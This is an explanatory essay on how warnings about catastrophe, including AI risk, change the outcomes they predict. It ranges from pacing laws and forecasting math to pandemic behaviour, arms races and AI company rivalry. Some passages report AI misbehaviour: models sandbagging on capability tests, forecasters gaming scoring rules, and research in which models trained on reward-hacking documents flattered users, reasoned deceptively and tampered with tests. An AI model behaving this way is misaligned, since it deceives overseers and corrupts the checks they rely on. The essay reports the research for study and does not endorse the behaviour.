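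Altman said in September that OpenAI could start on safety without an antitrust exemption, and the pauses so far support this, because each company acted alone. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily move on to discussing prices and customers. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on which safety agreements they would accept. Better still, Congress could require developers to stop at certain levels of danger, since companies that stopped to obey a law would not be conspiring. A law would also reduce the companies' need to trust one another, because each would know that its rivals faced the same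 penalty.

### What would a speed limit measure?

Amodei calls for such a law in his second essay. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI. It would block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

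OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two companies agree that a limit is necessary, but limiting how fast AI improves is different from limiting how capable it may become, because a developer could comply with a speed limit for years and still eventually exceed a limit on capability.

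Either kind of limit needs a measure that rivals accept. Computing power is the easiest to check because chips are large, expensive and hard to hide. California's safety law uses it to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But on 4 December Kaplan wrote, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. Better methods had contributed more to recent progress than bigger computers. A limit at that number would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover, though Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

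Measuring the speed of research directly is harder. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace relied on the company's own records and its staff's impressions. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, as measured by an internal index of its models' abilities, even though AI was writing most of its production code. By the end of November, its chief was calling AI's help in building newer models a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, but a regulator trying to enforce a limit on the speed of research would have to decide which to rely on.

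Testing what finished models can do seems fairer because it measures the abilities people fear, but it also gives a developer near the limit a reason to make its model underperform on the test. An evaluator who works on site at the company is more likely to notice this than an outside examiner who sees only the finished model and might never detect it.

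## Warnings that change what they predict

If laws or AI companies' own promises slow development enough to prevent a catastrophe, the people who forecast one in 2026 will have been wrong, partly because others believed them. The sociologist Robert Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy", which he defined in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as one that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Most of the essay concerned forecasts that bring about their own outcome. Suicidal prophecies are now usually called self-defeating forecasts.

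Merton thought that only human affairs work this way, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. Twenty years earlier, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued on the same grounds that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts have the same problem on a small scale. When an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

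A prediction in the strict sense is what the speaker expects to happen, given how people will respond to the danger, while a warning is what the speaker expects if people don't change what they're doing. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will die at 60 unless he quits has given a warning, and if he quits and lives to 80, she was not wrong. If she tells him only that he will die at 60, he can't know whether she meant a warning or a prediction.

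### Adams's law and sleepwalk bias

Scott Adams's law is that whenever a disaster approaches slowly enough for people to see it coming, "we find a way to avoid it". Farmers learned to grow more food, which averted the famine Thomas Malthus had feared. The Cold War ended without an all-out nuclear war, drillers found new ways to extract oil, and American government debt did not wreck the economy.

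Readers on LessWrong questioned most of these examples. One pointed out that Adams had cited a shrinking deficit, which is only the amount added to the debt each year, while the debt was still growing. Another doubted that the Cold War counted, because it ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone. A third objected that Malthus had predicted famine only if the population grew without limit. Some of the other disasters might not have happened even if nobody had tried to avoid them.

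There are also counterexamples, such as overfishing and tobacco. Doctors established in the 1950s that smoking kills, but worldwide deaths from it kept rising for decades. A defender of the law could reply that smoking has since declined in many countries and that the rest will follow. But the law sets no deadline, and if every unsolved problem counts as one that people will solve later, no evidence could refute the law. The most important exception, a disaster that killed everybody, would also leave no one to record it.

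In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) made the weaker claim that people overestimate how often others sleepwalk into disasters. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and Y2K, the date bug that programmers worked to repair before 2000. He accepted that people sometimes do sleepwalk, and that other errors might make us too optimistic overall.

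He proposed two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. For example, Manrubia and Zanette (2022) note in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* that the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa was far smaller than models had predicted. Those models included official containment measures but left out the changes people made to their own behaviour.

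The other cause is that speakers shift between predictions and warnings. Schubert suspected this might even be useful to them. Everyone knows somebody will do something about an impending disaster, so a warning of what will happen if nobody acts may not alarm people much. A flat prediction of disaster is more likely to get a response.

This second cause weakens his evidence. Forecasters who meant to warn made no mistake about how people would behave, so their failed predictions are not signs of a bias. One reader also listed disasters that people had time to prevent, including the First World War, which followed more than a month of diplomacy, and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert answered that these cases would count against him if someone had wrongly predicted that people would act, and that it was unclear whether anyone had. Another reader thought that only a representative sample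 of past forecasts could settle the matter, and that it would be hard to collect. Without one, sleepwalk bias is a plausible idea that rests on hand-picked examples.

Schubert later listed conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

- The disaster comes too fast for them to react.
- They can't easily observe it, or can't tell whether it will happen.
- Other concerns seem more urgent, especially to voters.
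- Conflict or free riding gets in the way.
- The problem is technically harder than it first looked.

He gave advanced AI as a possible example of the second, and the rivalry between AI companies is an example of the fourth. He also warned against treating his idea as a reason to relax, because an optimistic forecast can defeat itself too. Adams's law could fail in the same way, because if everybody believed it, fewer people would do the work it depends on.

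### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose the risk of some disaster is 60 per cent if nobody responds, and people take precautions that reduce it by half a percentage point for each percentage point of risk a trusted forecaster announces. If she announces a risk of A, the true risk is 0.6 − 0.5A.

| Announced risk | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
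| 100% | 10% |

If she announces 60 per cent, the risk falls to 30 per cent and she looks like a pessimist. If she foresees this and announces 30 per cent, people take fewer precautions and the risk is 45 per cent. Only 40 per cent is correct once people have heard it, because it solves A = 0.6 − 0.5A. Announcing 100 per cent would lower the risk most, to 10 per cent, at least until people noticed the exaggeration and stopped trusting her.

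Two 1954 papers showed that a forecast like the 40 per cent often exists. Grunberg and Modigliani considered market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered election forecasts that attract voters to the leading candidate or the underdog. Both papers assume that the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

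When a forecaster announces a single probability, at least one possible forecast must match the risk it produces, provided that the risk changes without jumping as her announcement rises from 0 to 100 per cent. If she announces 0 per cent, the resulting risk can't be lower than her forecast, and if she announces 100 per cent, it can't be higher. The resulting risk minus the announced risk therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, so it must equal zero for some announcement in that range. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

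If the response jumps at a threshold, there may be no forecast that matches the risk it produces. Suppose a government bans a dangerous technology whenever the announced risk is 50 per cent or more, and the ban cuts the true risk from 60 per cent to 10. Any announcement below 50 per cent then produces a risk of 60, and any announcement of 50 or more produces a risk of 10, so every announcement is wrong. If the government is less predictable, and the chance of a ban rises steadily from zero to certainty as the announced risk goes from 45 to 55 per cent, a correct forecast exists at 47.5 per cent. But missing it slightly leads to a much larger error, since announcing 46 per cent produces a risk of 55 and announcing 49 produces a risk of 40.

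Critics have questioned how far the theorem applies to real societies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a 1995 work by Henshel for the view that people's reactions are rarely continuous. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's conclusion depends on assumptions about society that mathematics can't supply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

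Even if the correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If half the people in the first example ignored it, the correct forecast would be 48 per cent instead of 40. In Palacio-Vera's own model, the forecaster doesn't need to know how many people believe the forecast, provided that enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do (for instance, helping when they think too few will) and everyone learns from mistaken expectations.

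Recent work on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict, does not require continuity. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can randomise and learn from many trials can always make forecasts that match outcomes on average. In the example of the ban, she could announce 49 per cent 78 times out of 100 and 50 per cent the other 22. Disaster would strike about 49 per cent of the time, as her forecasts implied. But listeners would always hear roughly the same number, although the true risk was sometimes 60 per cent and sometimes 10. Perdomo showed that forecasts can pass strict tests of this sort while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs repetition, so it suits predictions about thousands of heart patients better than predictions about a catastrophe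 that could happen only once.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will announce the fixed point either. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss an AI system that is rewarded for accurate forecasts and can influence the world by making them. According to *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, such a system may get a higher reward by announcing a forecast other than the fixed point.

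A common scoring rule counts a disaster as 1 and its absence as 0, and penalises the squared difference from the forecast. In the first example, announcing 40 per cent carries an expected penalty of 0.240. Announcing 42.5 per cent carries a slightly smaller one, 0.239, because it lowers the true risk to 38.75 per cent and so makes the outcome a little easier to predict. The rule can also reward a forecast that increases the risk. If the risk without any response were 100 per cent, the correct forecast would be about 66.7 per cent, but the best-scoring one would be 62.5 per cent, which would raise the true risk to 68.75 per cent.

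### When the response is steep or late

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond can revise her forecast as she learns. Suppose she first forecasts a 50 per cent risk, then each year announces the risk that resulted from her previous forecast. The correct forecast is 40 per cent in every row of this table, but people respond more strongly in each row than in the one above.

| Risk without a response | Points removed per point announced | Her first five forecasts |
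|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 50, 35, 42.5, 38.8, 40.6 |
| 80% | 1 | 50, 30, 50, 30, 50 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 50, 25, 62.5, 6.3, 90.6 |

Each year the error moves to the other side of 40, and its size is the previous year's multiplied by the number in the second column. The error shrinks if that number is below 1, stays the same size if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1. In the last row, people panic one year and do almost nothing the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version of this result for machine learning. Developers who keep retraining a model on data it has influenced will settle on a stable version if the influence is weak enough, but may never do so if the influence is strong.

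Delay can cause similar swings. Suppose the danger has stood at 60 per cent for some time, and people start aiming for 40 per cent, the level they are willing to tolerate. Each month they close half the gap they see. If their information is current, the danger falls smoothly to 50, then 45, then 42.5. If it is two months old, the danger falls past 40 to 25, because people are still reacting to the old figures. They then relax for too long, and it climbs back above 50. These swings slowly die down, but with information three months old they would get bigger.

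### Why worry can leave part of the danger in place

In the forecaster example, people stop worrying when the risk is low, so they cannot remove it entirely. If the risk reached zero and she announced this, they would drop their precautions and the risk would return to 60 per cent.

If people remove b points of risk for each point announced, the correct forecast is 60 ÷ (1 + b) per cent. That is 40 per cent when b is 0.5, 30 when b is 1 and 10 when b is 5. Stronger worry lowers the risk, but never to zero. It also makes the risk more sensitive to the forecast, so a forecaster learning by trial and error would never settle on the right figure if b were 5.

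People can do better if the precautions they take while worried outlast the worry. A dyke still holds back the river after the town has forgotten the last flood, if somebody maintains it. A law stays in force until politicians repeal it. Precautions that people must renew every day, such as staying at home, depend much more on continuing fear.

Keeping a danger at a low level is also less reassuring when a single occurrence would be disastrous. A town can live with a little flood damage every year. But if the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year for a century, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

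### What people did in the pandemic

Researchers could measure this kind of feedback during the Covid-19 pandemic because they could track deaths and people's movements from day to day. To separate the effects of fear from those of lockdown rules, Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) compared businesses in the same commuting area whose counties had different rules. It used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses from 1 March to 16 May 2020 (NBER, *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*).

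Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall, and the legal orders accounted for only about 7 of them. People had started staying away before the orders came into force. They stayed away more in counties with more deaths, and they switched from busy shops to quieter ones. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered by only about as much as the orders had reduced them. A follow-up reported in BFI's *Research Update Drivers of Economic Decline* found that policy orders had a similar effect later in the pandemic, 8.9 per cent compared with 7.7 per cent in the spring.

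The comparison probably understates the effect of government orders. An order in one county can alarm people in the next, whose caution the researchers would count as voluntary. Shop visits are also only a rough guide to infections. Still, the gap between 7 and 60 is large, and a forecaster who considered only the official rules would have missed most of the response.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled what such caution does to an epidemic. In their main example, each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions. People cut their contacts as deaths rise, which divides that number by

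1 + (d/c)^k,

where d is the number of deaths a day, c is the number at which people halve transmission, and k is how sharply they respond. While few people are immune, the epidemic stops growing when each infected person infects exactly one other. This happens when 3 ÷ (1 + (d/c)^k) = 1, which gives d = c × 2^(1/k).

In a population of 10 million with c set at 50, deaths level off at around 100 a day if k is 1, 71 if k is 2 and 59 if k is 4. People become more careful when deaths rise above this plateau and relax when deaths fall below it. Halving c makes people twice as sensitive to deaths and halves the plateau. With 71 deaths a day and a fatality rate of 1 per cent, about 7,100 people catch the disease daily. At that rate it would take two and a half years to infect two-thirds of the population, the point at which immunity alone would stop the epidemic from growing.

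Weitz and colleagues also tested a longer delay by raising the average hospital stay before death from 7 days to 28. People were then reacting to older infections, and deaths rose and fell in bigger waves. The plateau disappeared when people responded strongly to the total number of deaths so far. That total can't fall, so people stayed careful after the peak and deaths dropped quickly.

Deaths in many of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined declined much more slowly than they had risen, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that people are most careful when deaths peak, and Google's location data showed that people in most of these states had begun to move around more before the peak. Washington state fitted the model, and New York came close. Weitz and colleagues could reproduce the early rise in movement by assuming that people grew tired of staying at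 home but kept other precautions, such as masks. This doesn't prove that tiredness was the cause, since governors were also easing restrictions.

Manrubia and Zanette's model shows how people can become bold again even when their information is up to date. Each person becomes more careful as infections rise, and a little bolder every time she takes a risk and stays healthy. The epidemic comes in waves that get smaller, and each infected person infects about one other on average. Fewer people catch the disease than if nobody had reacted, but the epidemic lasts longer.

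### Saying what a forecast assumes

A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by making conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if people respond in a particular way. In the example of the ban, she could say that the risk was 60 per cent without a ban and 10 per cent with one. Both figures would remain correct whatever the government did, whereas any single figure she announced for the risk would have been wrong.

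In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 2.2 million Americans would die of COVID-19 if neither governments nor individuals changed their behavior, a scenario they called unlikely. Concluding that they were wrong because the actual death toll was different mistakes a warning for a prediction. This mistake is easy to make because of the preparedness paradox, in which a successful response can make the original danger look unreal.

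*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for climate change and AI. It suggests that climate scientists sound more alarming in the media than in their papers because they fear that mentioning society's likely response would weaken the worry that motivates it. Giving one forecast with action and one without would let them describe both the danger and the benefit of acting. This might also persuade people better than a warning alone, since fear appeals worked better when people heard that the recommended action was effective.

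Only one of the conditions in a set of conditional forecasts comes about, so nobody can directly check the forecast for the other. The conditions also need careful wording, so that the forecasts compare two responses to the same danger. Towns evacuate before the worst storms, so a forecaster may expect more deaths in towns that evacuate than in towns that don't, even though evacuation saves lives. Similarly, governments might regulate AI strictly only after something has gone badly wrong.

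Anyone who wants an overall probability of catastrophe still has to estimate how likely each response is. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that this explains at least some of the enormous disagreement about AI, because some people assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while others don't. The paper offers no data, but an example shows that the effect could be large. Suppose two people agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30 per cent without a strong response and 1 per cent with one. If one thinks a strong response is 95 per cent likely and the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely, their overall estimates will be about 2.5 per cent and 24 per cent, almost a tenfold difference even though they agree about the technology.

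Some disagreements are too wide for this explanation. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss the risk for several weeks. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. If a response can only help, the worried group must think the risk without one is at least 20 per cent. Sceptics who agreed would have to be at least 99.4 per cent sure that a response would remove the danger completely. Few people are that confident in governments or companies, so the two groups probably also disagree about how dangerous AI would be if nobody responded at all.

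## How worry can increase the danger

People who fear a technology can increase the danger, most obviously by hurrying to build it before somebody else does. Similarly, in the flooded town, each extra household that cleared its drain made the flooding worse once rubbish had jammed under the bridge.

### A race against a rival who had given up

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. When chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom five years later, he began to fear a German bomb. He helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned that one bomb might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Szilard and Einstein thought the bomb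 might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to arrive by ship.

Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) concludes that the Manhattan Project deterred nobody and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, including Soviet ones, since Soviet spies stole the project's secrets. It adds that the scientists were still right to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

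*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states keep getting into such situations. In a security dilemma, much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, even if none of them wants to attack. A householder can put bars on her windows without alarming her neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect a country's trade can also blockade nearby countries, which then feel less safe and build ships of their own.

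The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Both were true of the atomic bomb. A state without one could not defend itself against a state that had one, and a project begun out of fear looked just like one begun out of ambition. Even secrecy could alarm others. Szilard persuaded many physicists to stop publishing their work on fission so that Germany could not use it. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that such work had disappeared from foreign journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay.

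Germany fits the theory badly, because Jervis was describing states that mainly want to be safe, and Hitler wanted conquest. Historians also doubt that Szilard's letter mattered much. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) points out that the committee Roosevelt set up in response had concluded by early 1941 that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push to build one came later that year from Britain, whose scientists had found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), also found that the committee did not cause the later acceleration. She thought his secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, though that project was far behind for other reasons.

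This clears Szilard of most of the responsibility, but it was still fear of Germany that started the work. Two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had launched the British effort in 1940 with a memorandum that also warned of a German bomb. When the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the work no longer depended on that fear, and almost everybody at Los Alamos except Joseph Rotblat carried on.

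How far such a race goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one country adds 100 missiles and its rival feels safe again after adding 50. If each side keeps adding half of what the other just added, together they never add more than 200. If each side instead needs 120 missiles to answer every 100, the tenth addition alone is about 516. Jervis expected the race to level off where defence is cheaper than attack and to keep growing where it isn't.

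In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned missiles out like sausages. The United States rushed to catch up, but in 1961 its intelligence agencies worked out that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans about forty. The Bulletin's remedy is better intelligence, but intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American officials who expected the first Soviet bomb to take a decade were surprised to see it in 1949. Jervis also suggests becoming harder to hurt, because a country that could survive being second can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States was in that position. Supporters replied that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first, and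 President Truman sided with them in 1950.

### Building AI in order to make it safe

The founders of OpenAI feared that Google would develop AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world.

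Google had bought the leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, the year before. Musk said Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the dangers seriously, and he worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to create a dictatorship (Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). Emails OpenAI has published show Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The founders soon began to fear each other too. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself. Musk wanted to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, which he thought had a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google (Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024)).

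Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, gave a more scientific reason. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in models near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who avoided the most advanced systems would therefore learn less, and learn it too late. It also accepts that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and says the company must make every effort to avoid this. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until other companies' public models were nearly as capable.

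Critics think OpenAI and Anthropic made the race worse. One reader of the OpenAI emails argued that DeepMind had no real competition until Musk funded OpenAI out of fear. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone else to speed up the technology, partly by getting people like Altman interested in it. The designer Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic's document ignored the enormous incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate (Matuschak, in *Anthropic*). A reader who commented in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought the most important disagreement was over how much the company would intensify the race. These predictions have held up fairly well. Google hurried out a chatbot within months of ChatGPT's release, and by 2026 Anthropic was in the lead.

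The companies' best defence is that others would have built the technology anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI may therefore have brought powerful chatbots forward by only a year or two. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful developers should be at the front. It calls this strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes with some scorn.

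A careful newcomer to AI development can reduce the overall risk, but only if the extra competition doesn't add more risk than its care removes. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose AI from the existing companies carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, AI from the newcomer carries 10 per cent, and the newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of getting there first. Its entry would lower the overall risk to 17 per cent, before counting the effect of competition. If competition adds more than 3 percentage points to everybody's risk, the newcomer's entry increases the overall danger.

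The belief that a dangerous technology "will happen anyway" also becomes truer each time somebody acts on it. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on Katja Grace's blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares AI developers to rival cities that are all dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others' horses hold treasure. Grace asks whether knowing that other cities are pulling theirs in is reason enough to do the same if the horses might hold enemy soldiers. Her analogy fits a danger that harms whoever builds the technology. A city has a better reason to join in if one horse could destroy all the cities and it actually knows how to check for soldiers.

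### One precaution in place of another

Worry can also fade too soon. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber found that American farmers who were concerned about climate change usually altered how they grew their crops, insured themselves against price changes, or supported government action, but hardly ever did more than one of these, even where a combination would have protected them better. She called this single-action bias, and suggested that the first step relieves the worry that would have motivated the next. The farmers may also have had good reasons to stop, since one who has installed irrigation has less to fear from a drought and less money to spend on other precautions.

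A small private step that relieves worry could weaken support for larger public ones. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), using a scheme that enrols households in green electricity unless they opt out. In one of their six experiments, about 70 per cent of people backed a carbon tax when it was the only policy offered, but only about 55 per cent did when they could also choose the green default. People involved in policymaking showed the same tendency. The researchers attributed the drop to false hope, because the scheme seemed to offer a painless solution. When they told people how little it would achieve, the drop disappeared, and people still liked the scheme. Seth Werfel (2017) found that people in Japan who had just ticked off their energy-saving habits on a list were less willing to support a carbon tax.

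Other experiments found no such trade-off, or the reverse. Two that sent households reports on their water use make a useful comparison because they tried nearly the same thing:

| Experiment | Effect on water use | Effect on electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013), a block of flats in Massachusetts | Down 6% | Up 5.6% |
| Jessoe and colleagues (2021), homes in California | Down | Down 1.3 to 2.2% in summer |

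In Massachusetts, people seem to have felt that saving water entitled them to use more electricity. In California, people saved both, and using less hot water accounted for only about a quarter of the drop in electricity use. A 2019 meta-analysis by Alexander Maki and colleagues pooled 22 studies of how one green act affects others. People's intentions to do more rose slightly (d = 0.17), while their behaviour (d = −0.03) and support for policies (d = −0.01) barely changed. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Weber herself reported in 2021 that thinking about personal green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes raises it.

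The average effect is therefore close to zero, but a small loss of support can matter if the larger policy is far more effective. Suppose a carbon tax would cut emissions by 30 units and a green default by 1. Introducing the default would then be a mistake if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by more than about 3 percentage points. Hagmann and colleagues' result suggests that saying plainly how little the small measure will do is an easy safeguard. The same advice would apply to an AI company's six-week delay if senators treated it as a substitute for a law, but nobody has tested whether they do.

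### False alarms and fatalism

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks warnings of catastrophe are often dangerous themselves. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and essays from the same period, he points out that false alarms have had terrible results, such as the arms race that followed the supposed missile gap and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to remove weapons that did not exist. He also argues that people have limited money, brainpower and capacity for anxiety, so an imaginary danger leaves less for real ones. And people who hear often enough that humanity is doomed may see no point in making sacrifices to save it.

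A 2015 survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley gives some support to his last point. Of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, 24 per cent thought humanity had at least an even chance of being wiped out within a century. About half agreed that the future looked so grim that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. But almost 80 per cent agreed that people needed to transform their way of life to create a better future, so many must have agreed with both statements. The survey can't show whether warnings caused either attitude.

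Tornado warnings are the best way to study the effect of false alarms, because forecasters in the United States issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared places with different rates of recent false alarms and found that when the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than expected. This suggests that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. However, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that residents had little idea how often their local warnings had been false, and that the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Reported behaviour is weaker evidence than deaths, but the deaths don't show directly that people ignored the warnings.

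Even if false alarms make people complacent, forecasters may still be right to give warnings they are not confident in. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. If a precaution costs a thousandth of what the disaster would cost and reliably prevents it, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above one in a thousand. People who follow this rule will sometimes act on warnings that have nearly 999 chances in 1,000 of being wrong. They should expect long runs of false alarms, and such a run is only weak evidence that they were foolish to act. The environmental scientist Meadows (1998) drew a similar lesson from the story of the boy who cried wolf, noting that people remember he was wrong even though there was a real wolf.

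Price's rule assumes that the precaution is harmless. Pinker's examples, such as missiles and invasions, are precautions that were themselves dangerous. Szilard could have used the rule to argue for building a bomb, because a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been catastrophic. When the response could also cause a catastrophe, the low bar for taking a danger seriously applies to the response as well as to the original danger.

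A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Price replied that people can worry about both, and that rules made for today's systems will affect what is possible later. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi then tested the editorial's complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

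Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used only a few headlines, which can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. They also don't rule out competition for attention, which may be more limited than worry. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that the Covid-19 pandemic reduced people's attention to climate change but not their worry about it. Similarly, a parliamentary committee has limited time, so talk of extinction could displace other subjects from its agenda even if its members care about both.

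### Stories that AI models learn from

Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy was a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Warnings about AI could also be self-fulfilling, because developers train language models on text from the internet, including warnings and fiction about AI that deceives people. A model that learns from this text that AI systems deceive people might then do the same. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment".

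Language models can pick up behaviour from a description. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When they later asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it sometimes answered in German, though its training documents had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models on invented documents stating that Claude often engages in reward hacking, and others on documents stating that it never does. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test that checks a program. None of the documents demonstrated the cheating. The models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users, to reason deceptively and, in a few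 cases, to tamper with tests. Further training of the kind companies give models before release removed the worst behaviour but left some of the subtler effects.

Those researchers added documents to a model that had already learned most of what it knew. Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which is far fewer than leading models have. The researchers varied what the models read about AI, then described situations in which an AI could behave well or badly and recorded how often each model preferred the bad option:

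| What the model read about AI | Bad option chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% |
| The same, plus extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text, plus extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Later training the models to be helpful assistants shrank these differences but did not remove them. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent suggests that what people already write about AI does affect how models behave. But extra bad examples added only 6 points, while extra good ones removed 36, so developers can apparently improve behaviour much more than pessimistic writing worsens it.

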